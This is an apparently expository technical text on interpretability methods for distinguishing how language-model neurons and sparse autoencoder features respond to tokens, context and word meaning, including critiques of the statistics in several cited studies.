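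Across 47 models from six families, models tended to do better on six benchmarks when a smaller proportion of their information was about the current token and a larger proportion was about the preceding few. The correlation between token information and average performance was −0.38. Model size may explain part of this pattern, because among the models Conklin and colleagues followed during training, the smallest had more token information than the larger ones. Conklin and colleagues found their estimates reliable for contexts of up to three tokens. They included four-token estimates for reference, but these are less reliable because most four-token sequences are rare.

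These results describe entire models, with the information averaged over layers, but the chain rule also works for single units. For both the exclusive-or unit and the context unit, the token provides 0 bits and the context adds 1 bit. The chain rule, like the token share, therefore cannot separate context from interaction. To separate them, a researcher can measure the information from the token alone and from the context alone, then subtract both from the information they provide together. When the four combinations are equally common, this leaves 0 bits for the context unit, 0.19 for the conjunction unit and 1 for the exclusive-or unit.

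### Interactions in whole layers

Theory suggests that token and context interact little in some networks. Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, trained small transformers on artificial sequences, each produced by a hidden process such as a biased die. In their theory, once the sequence is long enough to reveal the process, a hidden state is the sum of an overall mean, a vector for the process and a vector for the current token, with no interaction. The theory covers sequences in which the next token depends only on the process and a limited number of recent tokens. It fails for a language of nested brackets, where the next token can depend on a bracket any distance back.

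Natural language also has long-range structure, and Houghton and colleagues found interactions in all six pretrained language models they examined. They compared the hidden states of 78 English words, such as "walk", when used as nouns and as verbs, and those of 49 nouns when used as subjects and as objects. They first divided each dimension by its standard deviation so that a few dimensions with extreme values would not dominate the analysis.

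The word accounted for 19% to 38% of the variance, its grammatical role for 1% to 3%, and the interaction between them for 2% to 8%. The remaining 56% to 72% came from differences between individual contexts. A label with two values, such as noun or verb, evidently leaves out most of the context's effect.

In the comparison of nouns and verbs, the interaction between word and role was larger than the effect of role alone. Changing a word from noun to verb therefore affects the response differently for different words, although this alone doesn't show whether the difference lies in meaning or grammar. The interaction was almost absent at the input and grew through the layers, as expected if the network gradually combines each word with its context.

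Part of this interaction may come from the network rather than the language. Houghton and colleagues also trained small networks on artificial languages in which they could switch the interaction off. With it off, networks with ReLU units still developed a small interaction, with a median share of 0.6% in the widest networks. It was distinguishable from zero in 45% of runs, compared with the 5% expected by chance. Linear networks cannot develop an interaction from such a language, because they can only add the effects of their inputs.

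## Changing the context and watching the response

Ordinary text rarely contains the same tokens in many different contexts. French words occur mostly in French text, and "mortgage" occurs mostly in text about money. A unit that seems to respond to a language or a topic may instead respond to the words that come with it. Researchers can separate the effects of words and context by removing the earlier text, replacing it, or inserting chosen tokens where they don't normally occur.

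### What observed text leaves open

A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a label from a network's activations, and a sparse probe uses only a few neurons, or just one. Gurnee and colleagues used sparse probing to find context neurons, which respond throughout one kind of text, in the Pythia language models. They averaged each neuron's activation over each of a set of passages from European Parliament debates in nine languages, and looked for single neurons whose average activation predicted the language. They then recorded the activations on individual tokens. One neuron responded almost only to tokens in French text and to French names in text in other languages.

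A high probe score doesn't show that a neuron responds to context, because the language of most words can be identified without context. Quirke, Heindrich and colleagues (2023), in *Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models*, studied a German neuron in the smallest Pythia model. They collected 10,000 of its activations on German text and 10,000 on English text and trained a probe to separate them with a single threshold. The probe reached an F1 of 0.97, compared with 0.67 for labeling every token German. If 90% of the tokens in German text never occurred in English, a unit that responded to exactly those tokens would have 100% precision and 90% recall, for an F1 of 0.95, even though its response didn't depend on context.

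The informative tokens are the ones that occur in both kinds of text, such as commas, numbers and names. Gurnee and colleagues compared a neuron's activations on the same token in different contexts. Many programming languages use the word "return", but one neuron in layer 6 of Pythia 1B responded to it only in Go code, so the neuron can't be responding to the token alone.

Even this comparison doesn't show which part of the context matters. "Return" usually follows different punctuation and indentation in Go than in Python, so the neuron might depend on the last few tokens or on the whole file. The French neuron is similarly ambiguous. All the passages came from parliamentary debates, so a neuron for formal political French would have scored as well as one for French in general.

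Gurnee and colleagues also set the French neuron to zero and measured the model's loss, or how badly it predicts the next token. In the model with 70 million parameters, the loss rose by 8% on French passages and hardly changed on others. In the model with 6.9 billion parameters, which has over 40 times as many neurons, zeroing one neuron raised the loss on French by only 0.2%. The smaller model evidently uses its neuron for French. But the experiment changes the neuron, not the text, so a neuron that responded only to French words could produce the same pattern.

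### Removing earlier tokens

The simplest way to change the context is to delete it. In *Neuron to Graph*, Foote, Nanda and colleagues (2023) automated this for every MLP neuron in a six-layer language model. For each neuron, they took texts that activated it strongly and found the token in each text where its activation was highest. They deleted everything before that token, then restored the earlier tokens one at a time, starting with the nearest, until the activation reached at least half its original value. The restored tokens are an estimate of the context the neuron needs.

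Foote and colleagues averaged the activations of 100 neurons in each layer at every length of context. Neurons in later layers needed a much longer context than those in early layers. The averages changed smoothly, but the activations of individual neurons tended to jump when a particular word returned to the context. One neuron in layer 4 depended on the nearby phrase "category: reptiles". Its activation also jumped at earlier occurrences of "idae", the ending of scientific names such as Gekkonidae, the gecko family.

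Foote and colleagues found the same trend without changing the text. They recorded which tokens activated a neuron in ten texts and predicted that the same tokens would activate it in ten others. On average, 45% of these predictions were correct in the first layer and only 20% in the last, although the last layer's predictions still covered 81% of the actual activations. Neurons in the last layer therefore tended to respond to tokens that had activated them before, but only in some of the places where those tokens occurred.

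Stopping at half the original activation can hide a large effect of context. Suppose a neuron's activation is 10 in the full text and 6 on the token alone. Under this rule, the neuron counts as needing no context, although context accounts for 40% of the activation. If the activation on the token alone is 4, the neuron counts as needing context. Reporting the activation at every length avoids this arbitrary cutoff. It also reveals any earlier words that lower the activation, which go undetected if the search stops before reaching them.

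Truncation changes a token's position as well as its context. If "bank" is the 200th token of an article, deleting everything before it moves it to position 1. This alone can change the response of a position neuron, or of a neuron that is unusually active at the start of the input.

Attention causes another problem, because the weights an attention head gives to the tokens must add up to 1. Suppose a head attends equally to every token and only the word "loan" affects the unit. In a text of 200 tokens, "loan" has a weight of 1/200. If truncation leaves ten tokens, including "loan", its weight rises to 1/10, so its effect on the unit's input is 20 times as large. A unit's response can therefore rise during truncation even though every deleted word was irrelevant.

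We can control for both problems by replacing the deleted tokens with the same number of tokens from an unrelated text. The table shows how three invented units respond to "bank" as the 200th token of a financial article, on its own, and after 199 unrelated tokens.

| The unit responds to | Full article | "bank" alone | "bank" after unrelated text |
|---|---|---|---|
| "bank" anywhere | 4 | 4 | 4 |
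| "bank" in a financial article | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| "bank" after position 100 | 4 | 0 | 4 |

Truncation gives the same result for the second and third units. The unrelated text tells them apart.

### Replacing the earlier text

In *Mapping the Timescale Organization of Neural Language Models*, Chien, Zhang and Honey (2020) replaced the text before a passage and measured how single units of a language model responded, a method neuroscientists had already used to study the brain. Their main model was an LSTM, a type of recurrent network. They took 77 long sentences from an English translation of *Anna Karenina*, each with two parts joined by a comma and "and". They kept the second part and replaced the first with 30 random passages from elsewhere in the novel. The second part had the same words in every version, so any difference in a unit's activation there had to come from the earlier text.

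For each unit, they measured how many words it took for this difference to fall by half. It took fewer than three words for about 70% of the 635 units analysed, and more than seven for about 13%. The results were similar with Wikipedia text instead of the novel, with a correlation of 0.82 across units. Most units in this network therefore depended mainly on the current word and the few before it, while a small group retained information for longer.

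The halving time doesn't measure how much the context affects a unit. If a unit's activation differs between contexts by 0.02 at first and by 0.01 ten words later, its halving time is long, although the context barely affects it. The size of the initial difference is also worth reporting.

The result also depends on where the replaced text ends. When Chien and colleagues ended the first part with a full stop, most units showed little context-dependence. The full stop had removed most of the earlier text's effect, so someone who replaced only complete sentences could wrongly conclude that these units ignore earlier text. Chien and colleagues also tried a different break within the sentence and got similar timescales for all but a few units.

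Most transformers, unlike LSTMs, receive an explicit signal for position, so a replacement text for a transformer should have exactly as many tokens as the original. A replacement adds new content as well as removing the old, so if a unit's response falls when a recipe replaces a financial article, the recipe may have suppressed it. Averaging the response over replacements from many subjects makes it less likely that the new content caused the fall.

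The choice of replacement also determines which property of the context the experiment tests. Chien and colleagues shuffled the words of the original first part, which kept its vocabulary but destroyed its grammar. They found that individual words explained much of the context's effect, but several units had longer timescales when the earlier text was coherent. To test common German three-token sequences in isolation, Quirke and colleagues placed each one after 20 random tokens drawn from the 100 most frequent in German. These tokens are recognisably German but have no grammar or topic, so a unit that responds normally after them doesn't need grammatical German context.

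Foote and colleagues also replaced single tokens. They substituted a padding token (a placeholder with no meaning) for one earlier token at a time and measured the fall in activation:

$$\text{importance} = 1 - \frac{\text{activation with the replacement}}{\text{original activation}}.$$

The paper prints the fraction upside down, which would give important tokens negative scores. This method keeps every other token in place, but it can miss redundant words. If either "loan" or "interest" is enough to activate a unit and the text contains both, replacing just one has no effect, so both get an importance of 0. The padding token is also an unusual input and may itself affect the unit.

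A researcher can also replace the token at which the response is read, for example by taking 100 passages and putting first "bank" and then "the" at the same position in each. This supplies combinations of token and passage that ordinary text lacks, so the researcher can divide the variance in the response cleanly into token, context and interaction shares. But some of the passages will make no sense, and a network may respond to "bank" in the middle of a recipe in ways that it never would in normal text. Choosing tokens that fit grammatically in all the passages reduces this risk.

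With images, the equivalent experiment changes an object's background. The object needs to stay the same size and in the same location. Cutting it out can create artificial edges, as in Gupta and Kumar's patch experiment.

Researchers can also change the context signal inside the network without changing the text. Quirke and colleagues fed German text to the model but held the German neuron at its average activation for English. On 189 three-token German sequences, this more than doubled the loss of the fully trained model. Later layers had come to rely on the neuron's signal to complete these sequences. However, Quirke and colleagues chose sequences for which the neuron mattered, so the result doesn't describe German phrases in general.

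When the same experiment was run on versions of the model from early in training, however, changing the German neuron hardly affected the predictions, even though the model already predicted the sequences well and the neuron already separated the two languages. The model came to depend on the neuron only gradually. Good predictions in the right context therefore don't show that the network uses a particular context signal to make them.

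### Inserting tokens into unrelated text

Token injection is the reverse of truncation. It places the tokens that most strongly activate a unit in text where the unit would normally be inactive, to see whether those tokens are enough to activate it.

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* used injection to test the claim that some sparse autoencoder features are "reasoning features". Several groups had given this name to features that respond more to text with step-by-step reasoning than to other text. But reasoning text also contains many stock words, such as "wait" and "therefore", and a feature for one of these words would also respond more to reasoning text.

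The researchers compared each of two collections of reasoning text, one with mathematics problems and one with general questions, with ordinary web text. They cut all the texts into 64-token passages and took each feature's highest activation in a passage as its response. For each combination of model, layer and collection, they kept the 100 features with the largest Cohen's d between reasoning and web passages.

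For each feature, they then found the tokens with the highest average activation and inserted three of them into web passages. They tried placing the tokens at the start, spreading them through the passage, and replacing random words with them. They also inserted short sequences of two or three tokens, and tokens together with the words that often precede them. They compared the passages with and without the insertion and classified the feature by its strongest result across these methods.

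| Class | Cohen's d | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Token-driven | 0.8 or more | below 0.01 |
| Partially token-driven | 0.5 to 0.8 | below 0.01 |
| Weakly token-driven | 0.2 to 0.5 | below 0.05 |
| Context-dependent | below 0.2 | or 0.05 and above |

In the 14 main combinations, between 45% and 90% of the features were at least weakly token-driven. Both extremes came from Google's Gemma 3 models on the mathematics problems, with 45% at layer 22 of the 12-billion-parameter model and 90% at layers 17 and 22 of the 4-billion-parameter model. In additional tests, the figure was as low as 43% in two older Gemma 2 models. It reached 96% when the researchers selected features from one of the Gemma 3 models by how often they were active instead of by Cohen's d.

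The lowest threshold is lenient. If the responses were normally distributed with equal spread, a d of 0.2 would correspond to an AUC of 0.56, so a passage with the inserted tokens would produce a higher response than one without them only 56% of the time. A d of 0.8 would correspond to an AUC of 0.71. With this stricter threshold, the share of features that qualify in the main combinations falls from 45–90% to 23–66%, and in the Gemma 2 models it is no more than 8%. The claim that a few tokens strongly activate many supposed reasoning features therefore holds much better for some models than for others.

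Activation levels also give more mixed results than the classes do. In layer 22 of the larger Gemma 3 model, the average activation was 417 for web passages, 550 after injection and 558 for reasoning passages, so injection closed 94% of the gap. The medians were 26, 69 and 144, so by that measure it closed only 36%. The averages depend heavily on a few very high activations, which injection reproduced better than it reproduced typical responses to reasoning.

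Position may explain part of the effect. In the same layer, placing the tokens at the start of the passage gave the strongest result for about 70% of the features. Inserting tokens there also shifts every other token and puts the inserted ones where activations are often unusual. Because the comparison passages had no insertion, the experiment can't separate the effect of these particular tokens from the effect of adding any tokens there. Inserting three unrelated tokens in the same places would control for this.

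The label "context-dependent" means only that the injected tokens failed to activate the feature. The feature might respond to a longer phrase, to punctuation or to a word ranked too low for the researchers to insert. It might also respond to the right token only in a suitable context, as the conjunction unit does, which is the only case that fits the label's usual meaning.

A "token-driven" feature can also depend strongly on context. Suppose a feature's average response is 0 in web text, 2 after injection and 10 in reasoning text, with a standard deviation of 2 in the first two cases. Its d for injection is 1, so it counts as token-driven, although its average response after injection is only a fifth of that in reasoning text. Injection can show whether the tokens are enough to raise the response, but measuring how much context adds also requires the response to the same tokens in their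 original surroundings.

The researchers then searched for counterexamples to 248 of the features that had survived injection. They gave a language model, Gemini 3 Pro, the texts that activated a feature and had it propose what the feature responded to. The model then generated non-reasoning passages that might activate the feature and rephrased reasoning passages so that they might not. A non-reasoning passage counted as a counterexample if the feature's response was above half of its maximum on reasoning text, and a rephrased passage counted if the response was below 5% of that maximum. The search lasted up to ten rounds and could stop early after three counterexamples of each kind.

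None of the 248 features was classified as a genuine reasoning feature. Many responded to phrases that introduce a plan or a problem, such as "Let's break down" and "We are given". Gemini 3 Pro also made the final classifications, and reported high confidence in 236 of them.

This is good evidence that the features are not clean detectors of reasoning, but the test is very strict. A search that adapts to a feature for up to ten rounds can probably find three exceptions for almost any unit. The French neuron might fail a similar test because it also responds to French names in other languages, although "French" is a reasonable description of it. Failing the test therefore shows that a description has exceptions, and how much they matter depends on how often they occur in ordinary text.

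For each model and layer, the researchers also compared the 100 features selected with mathematics problems and the 100 selected with general questions. This comparison doesn't depend on Gemini's judgement. The two lists shared only about 11 to 32 features. They should overlap much more if most of the features responded to reasoning in general, so most evidently respond to something more specific to each collection, such as its vocabulary, subject or style.

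### Predicting the effect of context from the weights

All these experiments require someone to choose which contexts or tokens to try. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* instead calculates from the weights which words in the surrounding text should affect a neuron. It does this for the first layer of GPT-2 Small, where the input to attention is only the tokens and their positions.

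The weight that an attention head gives to token $x_i$ at position $i$ is approximately

$$w_i = \frac{p_i\,c(x_i)}{\sum_j p_j\,c(x_j)}.$$

Here $p_i$ reflects how strongly the head favours that position and $c(x_i)$ how strongly it favours that token. The denominator makes the weights add up to 1. It depends on every token in the text, so the effect of one token changes with all the others, which is the main obstacle to a simple prediction.

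Some heads spread their attention widely and have only weak preferences among tokens. For these heads, the denominator is an average over many tokens, so it varies little from text to text, much as the average of many dice rolls stays close to 3.5. The method uses six such heads and takes their denominators from a single "calibration text". It treats them as constants for all other texts. The heads' combined effect on a neuron's input is then approximately

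$$\sum_i p_i\,s(x_i),$$

where the $p_i$ are now typical position weights for the six heads and $s(x)$ is a fixed score for each word in the vocabulary. A positive score means that the word raises the neuron's input wherever it occurs in the earlier text, by an amount that depends on its position.

The method selects a neuron only if the 20th largest of its word scores, ranked by absolute value, exceeds a threshold. This excludes neurons that depend on only a handful of words. Neuron 704, which qualifies, distinguishes Commonwealth from American English. Its scores are high for words such as "favour", "programme" and "London" and low for words such as "color", "program" and "Texas". It had not responded to the calibration text, so the method can find neurons without first observing them respond.

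A test on real text supports the approximation. At each position, the test replaced the current token with "the", ran the model, and compared the actual contribution of the six heads with the predicted one. Across 1,000 web texts, the median correlation for the selected neurons was 0.95, and the median share of variance left unexplained was 14%. A correlation of 0.95 would leave only about 10% unexplained if the predictions had the right scale and average, so some predictions are probably too high or too low throughout a text. For example, the method consistently underestimated the context's contribution to a neuron for religious text when the input was the Bible, because the Bible has an unusual proportion of common words such as "the" and "of", which changes the denominators. Computer code causes similar problems, and a calibration text from the same domain should help.

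The approximation adds up separate contributions from individual words, so it can't represent the effect of a phrase, and it captures word order only through the weight given to each position. It leaves out the other heads in the layer, some of which focus on nearby words. It doesn't extend directly to later layers, where each position already contains information from other tokens, or to models with rotary position encoding, where a head's preference between two words can change with their positions.

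For first-layer neurons, the predicted words are a good starting point for an experiment. With neuron 704, a researcher could change only the spelling of words in an article, such as "colour" to "color" and "programme" to "program", while keeping the current token and its position fixed. If the neuron's response falls as predicted, spelling alone is enough to change it. If the response hardly changes, it may depend more on other words, such as "London" and "Texas".

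## Telling a response to a word from a response to its meaning

A change of context can also change what a word means. "Bank" can mean a company that lends money or the land beside a river. A neuron that responds to the word in both senses may be responding only to the word itself. A researcher who overlooks this possibility might call the neuron polysemantic and conclude that the network has packed two concepts into it.

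Ait Hou and Hwa (2026) tried to measure how much of the apparent mixing in language models comes from shared words. They studied nine models with between 110 million and 70 billion parameters, and concluded that word form accounts for a substantial part of what researchers call polysemanticity. Their basic comparison is well designed, but they based many of their figures for single neurons on about ten sentences per meaning, which is too few.

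### Same word or same meaning

The sentences came from SemCor, a collection of 1960s texts in which people labelled words with senses from WordNet, a dictionary database. Ait Hou and Hwa left out common verbs such as "have" and "get", whose listed senses often differ only in grammar. For each of the remaining 407 nouns and verbs, they chose two clearly different senses, with 5 to 15 sentences per sense.

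They then used cosine similarity to compare the activations of a whole MLP layer at the target word in pairs of sentences. The sentences in a pair could share the word, the meaning, both or neither. The similarities in this table are invented.

| | Same meaning | Different meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Same word | "bank" (money) and "bank" (money): 0.70 | "bank" (money) and "bank" (river): 0.60 |
| Different word | "bank" (money) and "lender": 0.35 | "bank" (money) and "guitar": 0.30 |

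Sharing a word raises the average similarity from 0.325 to 0.65, an effect of 0.325. Sharing a meaning raises it from 0.45 to 0.525, an effect of 0.075. The difference between these effects, 0.25, equals the similarity when only the word is shared (0.60) minus the similarity when only the meaning is shared (0.35). Comparing the similarity between two senses of "bank" with the similarity between "bank" and its synonym is therefore enough to show whether word or meaning matters more.

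In the real models, the same word with different meanings consistently produced more similar activations than different words with the same meaning. Ait Hou and Hwa repeated the comparison in three of the models with 20 nouns in sentences from Wikipedia and found the same difference at every layer.

The comparison favours the word, because two occurrences of "bank" have exactly the same form, while synonyms rarely have exactly the same meaning. "Lender", for example, also covers people who lend money to friends. Some of the gap may therefore come from imperfect synonyms. But a large similarity between the two senses of "bank" can't come from a shared meaning, since Ait Hou and Hwa chose senses that are far apart in WordNet.

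### The lexical contribution ratio

To summarise the four similarities in one number, Ait Hou and Hwa use a lexical contribution ratio. A simple version, which they use as a check, is

$$\frac{S_{\text{word}} - S_{\text{neither}}}{S_{\text{both}} - S_{\text{neither}}},$$

where each $S$ is the average similarity of the pairs that share only the word, neither word nor meaning, or both. In the invented example this is (0.60 − 0.30)/(0.70 − 0.30) = 0.75, so three quarters of the extra similarity remains when the word keeps its form but changes its meaning.

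This version exaggerates the role of the word form if the unrelated words are different parts of speech. Of the 407 words, 38% are nouns and 62% are verbs, so random pairing would match a noun with a verb about 47% of the time. The two senses of a word in the study are always both nouns or both verbs, which may explain some of their similarity. The main version of the ratio reduces this problem by also taking synonyms into account, though only 251 of the words had a usable synonym. This ratio is negative when sharing a meaning matters more than sharing a word.

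A high ratio is unsurprising in the first layers of a network, which have combined little context with each word. As a baseline, Ait Hou and Hwa calculated the ratio for token embeddings, the vectors a model looks up for each token before any layer runs. The table compares this baseline with the main ratio in the MLP layers of six models.

| Model | Token embeddings | First layer | Next layer reported | Lowest layer |
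|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.63 (2nd) | 0.29 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.70 (2nd) | 0.27 |
| BERT | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.57 (2nd) | 0.21 |
| ELECTRA | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.53 (2nd) | 0.25 |
| Pythia-12B | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.52 (6th) | 0.29 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.41 (6th) | 0.25 |

In the four models that read text from left to right (all but BERT and ELECTRA), the ratio in the first layer is above the baseline. Ait Hou and Hwa take this as evidence that the network amplifies the effect of word form. But the increase is only 0.02 to 0.03 in three of these models, and by the next layer reported, the ratio is below the baseline in all of them, so the networks reduce the influence of word form for most of their depth.

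The ratio never reaches zero, but in a left-to-right model this doesn't necessarily mean the neurons are insensitive to meaning. In "She sat on the bank of the river", the word "river" settles the meaning of "bank" but comes after it. GPT-2 processes "bank" without access to later words, so its neurons can't respond to the difference in meaning at that point. BERT and ELECTRA process the whole sentence at once, which may be why they reached lower ratios than GPT-2. A fairer test of GPT-2 would use only sentences in which the clue comes before the ambiguous word.

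The Wikipedia sentences also gave very different values from SemCor. In GPT-2, the ratio fell from 0.98 in the first layer to 0.57 in the last on Wikipedia, and from 0.74 to 0.29 on SemCor. Ait Hou and Hwa describe the two patterns as closely matching, which is true of the direction of change but not of the values. A ratio of this kind depends on the words and sentences used to measure it as well as on the model.

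### The Sense Selectivity Index

The lexical contribution ratio describes a whole layer. To score single neurons, Ait Hou and Hwa use the Sense Selectivity Index (SSI), which is the absolute value of Cohen's d between a neuron's responses to the two senses of a word. They call a neuron sense-selective if its SSI is above 2 and sense-blind if it is below 0.5. In the 12-layer GPT-2, BERT and ELECTRA models, fewer than 1% of the neurons in any layer were sense-selective. GPT-2 had 22 to 27 sense-selective neurons among the 3,072 in each layer.

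The low percentage partly reflects a strict threshold. Ait Hou and Hwa say that 2 follows the convention for a large effect and 0.5 the convention for a small one. Lakens (2013) explains in *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science* that the usual benchmarks are 0.2 for a small effect, 0.5 for a medium one and 0.8 for a large one, and that even these are arbitrary. If responses are normally distributed, an SSI of 2 corresponds to an AUC of 0.92. A neuron with an SSI of 1 would have an AUC of 0.76 and count as neither selective nor blind. Ait Hou and Hwa found roughly twice as many selective neurons when they lowered the threshold from 2 to 1.5.

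They also looked for "form detectors", neurons that respond to a particular word form. They could find these without sense labels by comparing a neuron's responses to the word with its responses to other words. They found that 67% of the form detectors were sense-blind, which seems to confirm that most respond to the word regardless of its meaning.

### How many neurons would look blind by chance

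The 67% is hard to interpret without knowing how often a neuron would fall below 0.5 by chance. The figures that follow are our own calculations, not the study's, and assume that responses are normally distributed and have the same variance for both senses of the word.

Lakens gives the link between Cohen's d and the t-statistic. With $n$ sentences per sense, it is

$$t = \frac{d}{\sqrt{1/n + 1/n}} = d\sqrt{n/2}.$$

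With ten sentences per sense, a d of 0.5 gives a t of 1.12. If the neuron responds equally to both senses on average, t follows a t-distribution with 18 degrees of freedom and lies between −1.12 and 1.12 about 72% of the time. The table shows how often such a neuron would be assigned to each class.

| Sentences per sense | SSI below 0.5 ("blind") | SSI above 2 ("selective") |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 55% | 1.3% |
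| 10 | 72% | 0.03% |
| 15 | 82% | less than 0.001% |

With ten sentences, only about 72% of form detectors should count as blind even if all of them ignore meaning. The reported 67% is a little lower, so some of the neurons may respond to meaning, or all of them may respond to it weakly. If every form detector had a true d of 0.2, about 68% would still have an SSI below 0.5.

Weak differences can add up across neurons. If 100 neurons each had a true d of 0.2 and their random variation were independent, a weighted sum of their responses could have a d of 2, enough to tell the two senses apart in most sentences. Real neurons aren't independent, so the combined signal would probably be weaker. But a network could still distinguish the meanings of "bank" using neurons that each seem insensitive to meaning when measured alone.

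Larger differences can go unnoticed too. At ten sentences per sense, about 48% of neurons with a true d of 0.5 would count as blind, as would about 25% of those with a true d of 0.8, a large effect by the usual benchmarks. At that sample size, a measured d of 0 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.9 to 0.9. Narrowing it to ±0.5 takes about 31 sentences per sense, and ±0.2 takes about 190. Any claim that a neuron is blind should include this interval and show that it excludes differences large enough to matter.

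The number of sense-selective neurons expected by chance depends on how many sentences each sense has. With ten sentences per sense, chance would produce only about one such neuron in a GPT-2 layer, far fewer than the 22 to 27 reported, but with five it would produce about 41. If the words were spread evenly between 5 and 15 sentences per sense, chance would make about 0.2% of neurons selective on average. The reported shares in the 12-layer models are between 0.5% and 0.9%, so a quarter to a half of the selective neurons could be accidental. Small samples also inflate d slightly. The correction Lakens recommends would lower an SSI of 2 to 1.92 with ten sentences per sense and to 1.81 with five.

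Real responses are often far from normally distributed, with many values near zero and a few high ones, so the exact percentages will differ. A permutation test, which shuffles the sense labels and recalculates the index, would give better estimates for these neurons.

### Accuracy below chance

Ait Hou and Hwa also trained probes to predict a word's sense from groups of neurons. The probes were over 90% accurate with sense-selective neurons but only 42% accurate with sense-blind ones. Ait Hou and Hwa describe the 42% as near chance. But if a word's two senses are equally common, a probe using neurons that carry no information about meaning should be right about 50% of the time. An accuracy clearly below that suggests a problem with the method.

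One possible cause is circular analysis, or double dipping, which *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (2009) defines as using the same data both to select what to analyse and to analyse it. The paper warns that this distorts results and invalidates statistical tests. It usually makes an effect look too strong, but it can make the effect look too weak if neurons are selected for lacking it.

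Suppose a neuron has the same mean response $m$ in ten sentences of sense A and ten of sense B. We set aside one sentence of sense A, with a response of $m + \delta$, and try to identify its sense from the other 19. The mean of the remaining nine A sentences is $m - \delta/9$, so the response we set aside is $\tfrac{10}{9}|\delta|$ from the A mean but only $|\delta|$ from the B mean. The response to every other sentence is likewise closer to the mean of the wrong sense when that sentence is set aside, so a classifier that picks the nearer mean is wrong every time.

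The effect is weaker when neurons are selected for a d below 0.5 rather than exactly 0. For a neuron with no true difference between the senses, the squared distance to the correct mean then averages about 1.11 times the variance of the neuron's responses, compared with 0.97 times for the wrong mean. So a probe that combines many such neurons can easily fall below 50% accuracy.

Neuroscientists have run into a similar problem. Snoek, Miletić and Scholte (2018), in *How to control for confounds in decoding analyses of neuroimaging data*, tried to predict people's gender from brain scans without relying on brain size. When they removed the effect of brain size from the whole dataset before splitting it into training and test sets, accuracy fell significantly below chance in some analyses, because the procedure had left less signal in the data than chance alone would produce. The bias disappeared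 when they estimated the effect from each training set separately.

The method of testing can also cause below-chance accuracy, even without any selection. In leave-one-out testing, a researcher trains a probe on all the sentences except one, tests it on that sentence, and repeats for every sentence. If there are ten sentences of each sense, setting aside one of sense A leaves nine of A and ten of B. A probe that finds no useful pattern will tend to predict the more common sense, B, which is wrong. Austin, Pe'er and Korem (2024), in *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation*, measured this effect with random data. Regularised logistic regression, a standard probe, had an average AUC of 0.23 instead of 0.5. Removing one random training example of the class opposite to the held-out example's each time restored the balance and brought the AUC back to about 0.5.

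Either cause could explain the 42%, so that figure is poor evidence that sense-blind neurons ignore meaning. The more familiar kind of double dipping could have inflated the figure of over 90% for selective neurons. If a researcher picks the neurons that best separate 20 sentences and then tests a probe on the same 20, some of the probe's accuracy will come from accidental differences.

Ait Hou and Hwa answer the charge of circularity in several ways. They found the same contrast between selective and blind neurons at other SSI thresholds, but changing the threshold doesn't help if the same sentences still determine which neurons pass it. The form detectors are a better answer, since selecting them requires no sense labels. Their selection is therefore not circular, but small samples are still a problem because the 67% depends on an SSI threshold of 0.5. The most convincing answer is an experiment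 that removed neurons and measured the effect on held-out sentences.

### Removing neurons and directions

In that experiment, Ait Hou and Hwa tested whether GPT-2 could distinguish between senses of a word. They compared the probabilities it gave to words associated with each sense, such as "loan" and "account" for one sense of "bank" and "river" and "shore" for the other. GPT-2 favoured the correct sense 73% of the time. Ablating the sense-selective neurons lowered this by 8 percentage points, while ablating sense-blind neurons lowered it by less than 1. Neurons selected by chance would be unlikely to have such an effect on new sentences, so at least some of the selective neurons probably help GPT-2 to distinguish meanings.

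The results for perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, are much weaker. Ablating neurons selective for sense A raised perplexity by 0.55, but ablating randomly chosen neurons lowered it by 0.64. Because the random ablation had the larger effect, the increase of 0.55 could easily be noise, unless the random changes average out to nearly zero over many repetitions. Ait Hou and Hwa acknowledge that the effects are small and say their main evidence is the order of the similarities between sentence pairs.

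For ten words, they also compared how specific the damage from ablation was to one sense. Ablating sense-selective neurons was 5 to 72 times more targeted than ablating sense-blind ones. Ratios like these can become very large when the denominator is close to zero, so the damage to each sense would be more informative.

They then looked for a small set of directions in a layer's activation space that represent word form, and removed them. In GPT-2, removing 20 directions, or 0.7% of the total, lowered the average lexical contribution ratio from 0.65 to 0.41, and removing 50 made it negative. They report that this filtering also made word senses easier to identify and edits to a model's knowledge more selective.

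Ait Hou and Hwa's explanation of this result doesn't match their numbers. Before the removal, sentences that shared only a word were more similar than sentences that shared only a meaning, by 0.119. They report that removing 50 directions raised the first similarity by 0.031 and lowered the second by 0.116. That would widen the gap to 0.266, but they report a gap of −0.028, which is exactly what reversing both signs gives. The simplest explanation is that the signs are wrong, and that removing the directions made different senses of a word less similar and synonyms more similar. One would expect this from removing word form.

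### Word senses in sparse autoencoder features

If a neuron mixes two senses of a word, a sparse autoencoder should ideally split them into separate features. Ait Hou and Hwa found that 18–36% of the features active for a word blended its senses, meaning they were active for both and had an SSI below 0.5. An autoencoder with 128,000 features did no better overall than one with 32,000.

This percentage could be too high or too low. With ten sentences per sense, a feature with a real but moderate preference for one sense will often count as blended, while about 28% of the features with no preference will have an SSI of 0.5 or more and so not be counted.

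A blended feature also may not be specific to the word. One feature, which the website Neuronpedia labels "intensifying adjectives", was sense-blind for 232 unrelated words, more than half of the words in the study. Ait Hou and Hwa present it as an example of a feature that responds to word form, but a feature that responds to so many unrelated words isn't a detector for any one of them. It doesn't distinguish the senses of "bank" because it isn't specific to "bank", and it may respond to something else that these sentences have in common. To show that a feature responds to a word form, a researcher also has to show that it responds much more to that word than to others.

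Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words*, used a test that also penalises features for separating uses of a word that have the same meaning. They collected 1,112 pairs of sentences that share a word, half with the same meaning and half with different meanings. In one pair, "space" means outer space in one sentence and the gap between someone's teeth in the other. For each pair, they checked whether the sparse autoencoder feature with the highest activation on the word was the same in both sentences. Ideally, the top feature is the same if and only if the meaning is.

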